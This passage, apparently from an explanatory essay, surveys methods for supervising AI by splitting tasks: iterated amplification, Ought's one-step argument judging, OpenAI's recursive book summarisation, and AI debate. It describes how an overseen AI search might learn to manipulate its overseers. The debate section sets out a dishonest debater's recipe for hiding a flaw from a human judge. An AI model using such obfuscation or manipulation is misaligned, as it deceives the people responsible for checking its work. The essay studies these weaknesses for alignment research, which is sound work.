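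Their main example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. H starts by asking which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the model split these subquestions further. Usefulness depends on which groups of passengers each design serves well, how many people will travel, and how often the service will fail. Cost includes construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. To estimate construction costs, a copy can look for comparable projects and work out how the proposed design differs from them.

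H then combines the answers, or gives them to a final copy of the model and asks it the original question. Christiano and colleagues argue that this copy will do better than one that hasn't seen the subanswers, so the model can learn from it. That is plausible if the subanswers are reasonably good and balanced. But a copy that reads ten careful pages about costs and one vague page about passengers might choose worse than a copy that reads nothing.

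The parts of the question also affect one another. Suppose one copy forecasts passenger numbers assuming a train every five minutes, while another estimates running costs assuming one every fifteen. Both estimates may be accurate, but H can't combine them because they describe different services. H can avoid this by asking the questions in order and stating the first copy's assumption in the second question, provided H realises that the train frequency matters.

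Value judgments are another difficulty. H is supposed to supply them when combining answers, but the example also includes them among the smallest subquestions. One of these, about weighing immediate costs against distant ones, is to evaluate "our intrinsic time preferences". If a copy of the model answers it, the model has made a value judgment that could decide between the designs.

They also point out that human organizations often do much better than individuals, despite office politics. This is good evidence that divided work can succeed. However, the staff of a transit agency have years of experience and can talk to each other about the whole project. An organization also has far more working hours than one person, so its success doesn't show that dividing the work is better than giving one worker the same total time.

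The training loop doesn't need to pass that stricter test, because many calls to the model together only have to answer better than one call. But developers can instead let a single model reason for longer about the undivided question. If that gives better answers for the same computation, they have little reason to split questions, except to make the work easier for people to supervise.

### Workers who live for one day

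In the exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky says he thinks that a group of copies of an intelligent agent, each running for at most one day, could not invent Hessian-free optimization. Each copy starts the day knowing only arithmetic and could understand algebra by the end of it.

Hessian-free methods are used to train neural networks. The slope of the error shows which way to adjust each parameter, and second derivatives show how that slope changes. A full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Hessian-free methods use some of this information without writing out the table.

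Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example. Thinking of acceleration can give someone a rough idea of second derivatives, but he knows of no metaphor that would let a person without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. The one-day limit comes from the training method, since developers couldn't collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month.

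The group might still succeed by following instructions that none of its members understand. Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and the whole system holds a conversation in Chinese. Searle used the experiment to argue that the system doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand what the person doesn't, and he concludes that the person can't control what it says. If the system orders a meal, for example, the person has no way to ask for the food they like.

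In the same way, the good intentions of the group's members affect only what the members understand. If they don't understand Hessian-free optimization, they can't tell whether the group is using it for good or evil. Letting them depart from the rules doesn't help, because they don't know when to. Yudkowsky calls such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He adds that the group might end up running a search for whatever its members approve of. A search much more intelligent than they are would probably learn to manipulate them.

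Christiano replies that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures. On this view, H has to avoid setting up a process that searches for high scores on the wrong measure, but doesn't have to follow every calculation. It is unclear whether H could recognise such a process in a subject H doesn't understand.

Distillation doesn't settle the matter. A trained model could retain what earlier rounds worked out, so nobody would have to relearn algebra every day, and H could get a derivative from the model as people now get one from a calculator. But H would then be passing on symbols without understanding them, which is what Yudkowsky fears.

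Christiano sees this as a disagreement about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and proposes to settle it by experiment. In 2018, he thought inventing new algorithms was far beyond existing machine learning, so he wanted simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Hubinger later described a similar limit on the method, which won't solve hard problems if they require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. He adds that only the kind of person whose work the model learns from needs to be able to split hard tasks, not an arbitrary, untrained person.

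### Judges who each see one step

Ought (2020) tested a much easier kind of divided work in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Each claim had to be at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert built the best case for the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

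Judges who had not read the review then rated single steps. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another saw the main claim and was told to assume the subclaims were true. At least four judges rated each step from 0 to 100 per cent. The group accepted a claim only if the judges' combined ratings were high enough at every step.

Ought compared this with showing judges the claim alone, and with showing them the claim and quotations but no subclaims. It collected 2,722 judgments in all.

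| What the judges saw | Judgments per claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 17 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 7 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of the claim, subclaims and quotations | 32 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of about 51 per cent, so the divided group learned something from the arguments. But these figures are favourable, because Ought chose how to combine the ratings, and how high they had to be, separately for each row after seeing the results. Another setting reduced the accuracy of the divided arguments from 69 to 59 per cent. Ought also says that the results don't show a real difference between the last two rows, although the last took more than four times as many judgments.

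Many mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured "a group of high-school activists". Quotations from a review called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. Other parts of the review suggested that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the expert arguing against the claim couldn't fit that evidence into a short quotation.

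In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Both were true, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked this gap, which no quotation could show directly. Ought examined nine false claims that the group had accepted, and in eight of them judges had missed a lack of evidence.

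A rule that rejects a claim for one weak step becomes very strict as the tree grows. Suppose that every claim has three subclaims and that judges approve a sound step 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps. A sound argument then passes about 66 per cent of the time in a four-step tree like those in the experiment, but almost never in a tree with three more levels, which has 121 steps. Ought expected larger trees to help because each step could be simpler, but judges would have to approve each sound step 99.4 per cent of the time for a sound 121-step argument to pass even half the time.

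The experiment did not show that the divided group could beat one person given equal effort, because Ought did not test a single judge who spent the same total time on the whole review. The experts had read the whole review, but Ought used their opinions as the correct answers, so the group could at best match them. A typical review also takes only a few minutes to read, whereas Ought eventually aimed to judge claims about whole collections of books.

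### Summarising a book in pieces

OpenAI tried a much longer task the following year. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, but the training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

A simple program cuts the book into pieces, and the model summarises each one. The program joins several of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarises the result. This continues until there is one summary of the whole book. The model's input also includes earlier summaries from the same level, which provide some context from earlier in the book.

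People trained the model by writing summaries of single pieces and choosing the better of two summaries, without having to read the whole book. Each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much if they had read the whole book. This saving is the strongest practical evidence here for dividing a task, because it let people supervise work that would otherwise have taken them days to check.

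Wu and colleagues, including Christiano, describe the method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. No person has to find the subquestions, because every subtask is to summarise some text. In that respect the method is closer to Go than to the transit example. Wu and colleagues did not train a model to summarise a whole book in one step, so they left out distillation of the complete task.

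The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, as listed by Goodreads. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15 per cent scored 5. Some human summaries also scored 5 or 6, but the model's average was much lower than the human average.

The people had read the whole book, which took far more human time than the model's summaries did, so the effort wasn't equal. Wu and colleagues also didn't compare their system with a model that read the entire book using the same amount of computation. GPT-3 could not have read an entire book. The experiment shows that dividing the task made it possible for this model, but not that dividing it is the best approach.

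Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single stage, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next. Training at every level of the tree worked no better than training only on the first group of pieces and their combined summary. The final model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than an earlier one.

Some mistakes again came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

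Other information disappears gradually. If each of three levels shortens its text to a seventh, a book of 100,000 words becomes a summary of about 290. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which love or resentment builds up through many small details. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the final summary misses one of the book's main themes. Raters compared each summary only with the text the model had been given, so they had no reason to mark it down for the missing theme. The final summary can be wrong even when every step was reasonable, which is a mild form of Yudkowsky's complaint.

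A person who chose subquestions for a particular purpose might do better than a fixed program. To learn how two characters come to resent each other, they could ask about the resentment in every chapter. Wu and colleagues also suggest learning how to divide the task, but they don't expect this to solve every problem. A reader has to suspect that resentment matters before asking about it, and in a mystery novel an important clue may look irrelevant until the end.

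### Flaws that nobody can locate

Dividing an argument can also hide a mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests in which people argued for competing answers to physics questions before a human judge. The debaters split their arguments into smaller claims, and the judge followed one branch at a time. An honest debater was supposed to win by directing the judge to the false claim. But a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was.

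Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians can quickly prove that it has smaller factors, but finding them is extremely hard. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number N, and makes the subclaims that no prime factor is less than N and that none is greater than N. At least one subclaim must be false. If the honest debater could always tell which, about a thousand such answers would be enough to find a factor. Because finding one is so hard, the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere.

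Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because a debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than proving they exist. They were more worried about the physics questions, which concerned things like icebergs and trains on circular tracks. They describe a general recipe for the dishonest debater:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if it is wrong.
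2. Argue that the subclaim is true and supports your answer.
3. Repeat this many times.

If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one of ten subclaims is false. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If the argument has a thousand steps and only one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

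Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. In one physics problem, the honest argument had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single part to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable. The dishonest debater could also claim that the honest argument contained a mistake that nobody could find.

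Similarly, a move in Go may look good because neither player can find the one reply that refutes it. A program can still win with such a move if its opponents can't find the reply either. But the correct answer to a question about a bridge or a medicine doesn't depend on whether anyone can find the mistake in an argument about it.

Barnes and Christiano think the problem may be an important limit on iterated amplification as well as debate. They had hoped that a person could trust a huge argument after checking a few well-chosen parts. They now think people can rely on a divided argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes, or if it would still hold despite a few. They point out that if there is enough computation to check every step, the debaters could write out their whole arguments and have a model check them. Dividing the argument then has no clear advantage for the same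 effort. They do not compare the debates with a single judge who had as much time to study each question.

A further difficulty is that experts often know things they can't prove in small steps. A physicist may recognise the right answer from long experience. An argument for that answer that a layperson could follow might have thousands of parts and little connection to how the physicist reached the answer. AlphaGo Zero's network also estimates values without giving an argument, but people can check those estimates against the results of games.

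*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. In the older method, one debater splits a problem into parts and answers each one, and the other has to pick out a wrong answer. In the new method, the second debater only has to estimate the probability that each answer is right. If the first debater can't tell the false answer from the true ones either, it can't show that the estimates are wrong. The paper supports this with a mathematical proof but doesn't test whether the method beats a single judge or model given equal effort.

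The proof requires the final answer to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change it much. An argument with 100 independent steps that all have to be true isn't stable. It has a 37 per cent chance of being true if each step has a 99 per cent chance, but a 90 per cent chance if each step has a 99.9 per cent chance. Three independent arguments, each sufficient on its own, are much more stable. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 99.2 per cent, and if each has a 75 per cent chance, it is still 98.4 per cent. A person dividing a hard question would therefore do better to look for several short, independent arguments than to build one long chain, although some questions may not have them.
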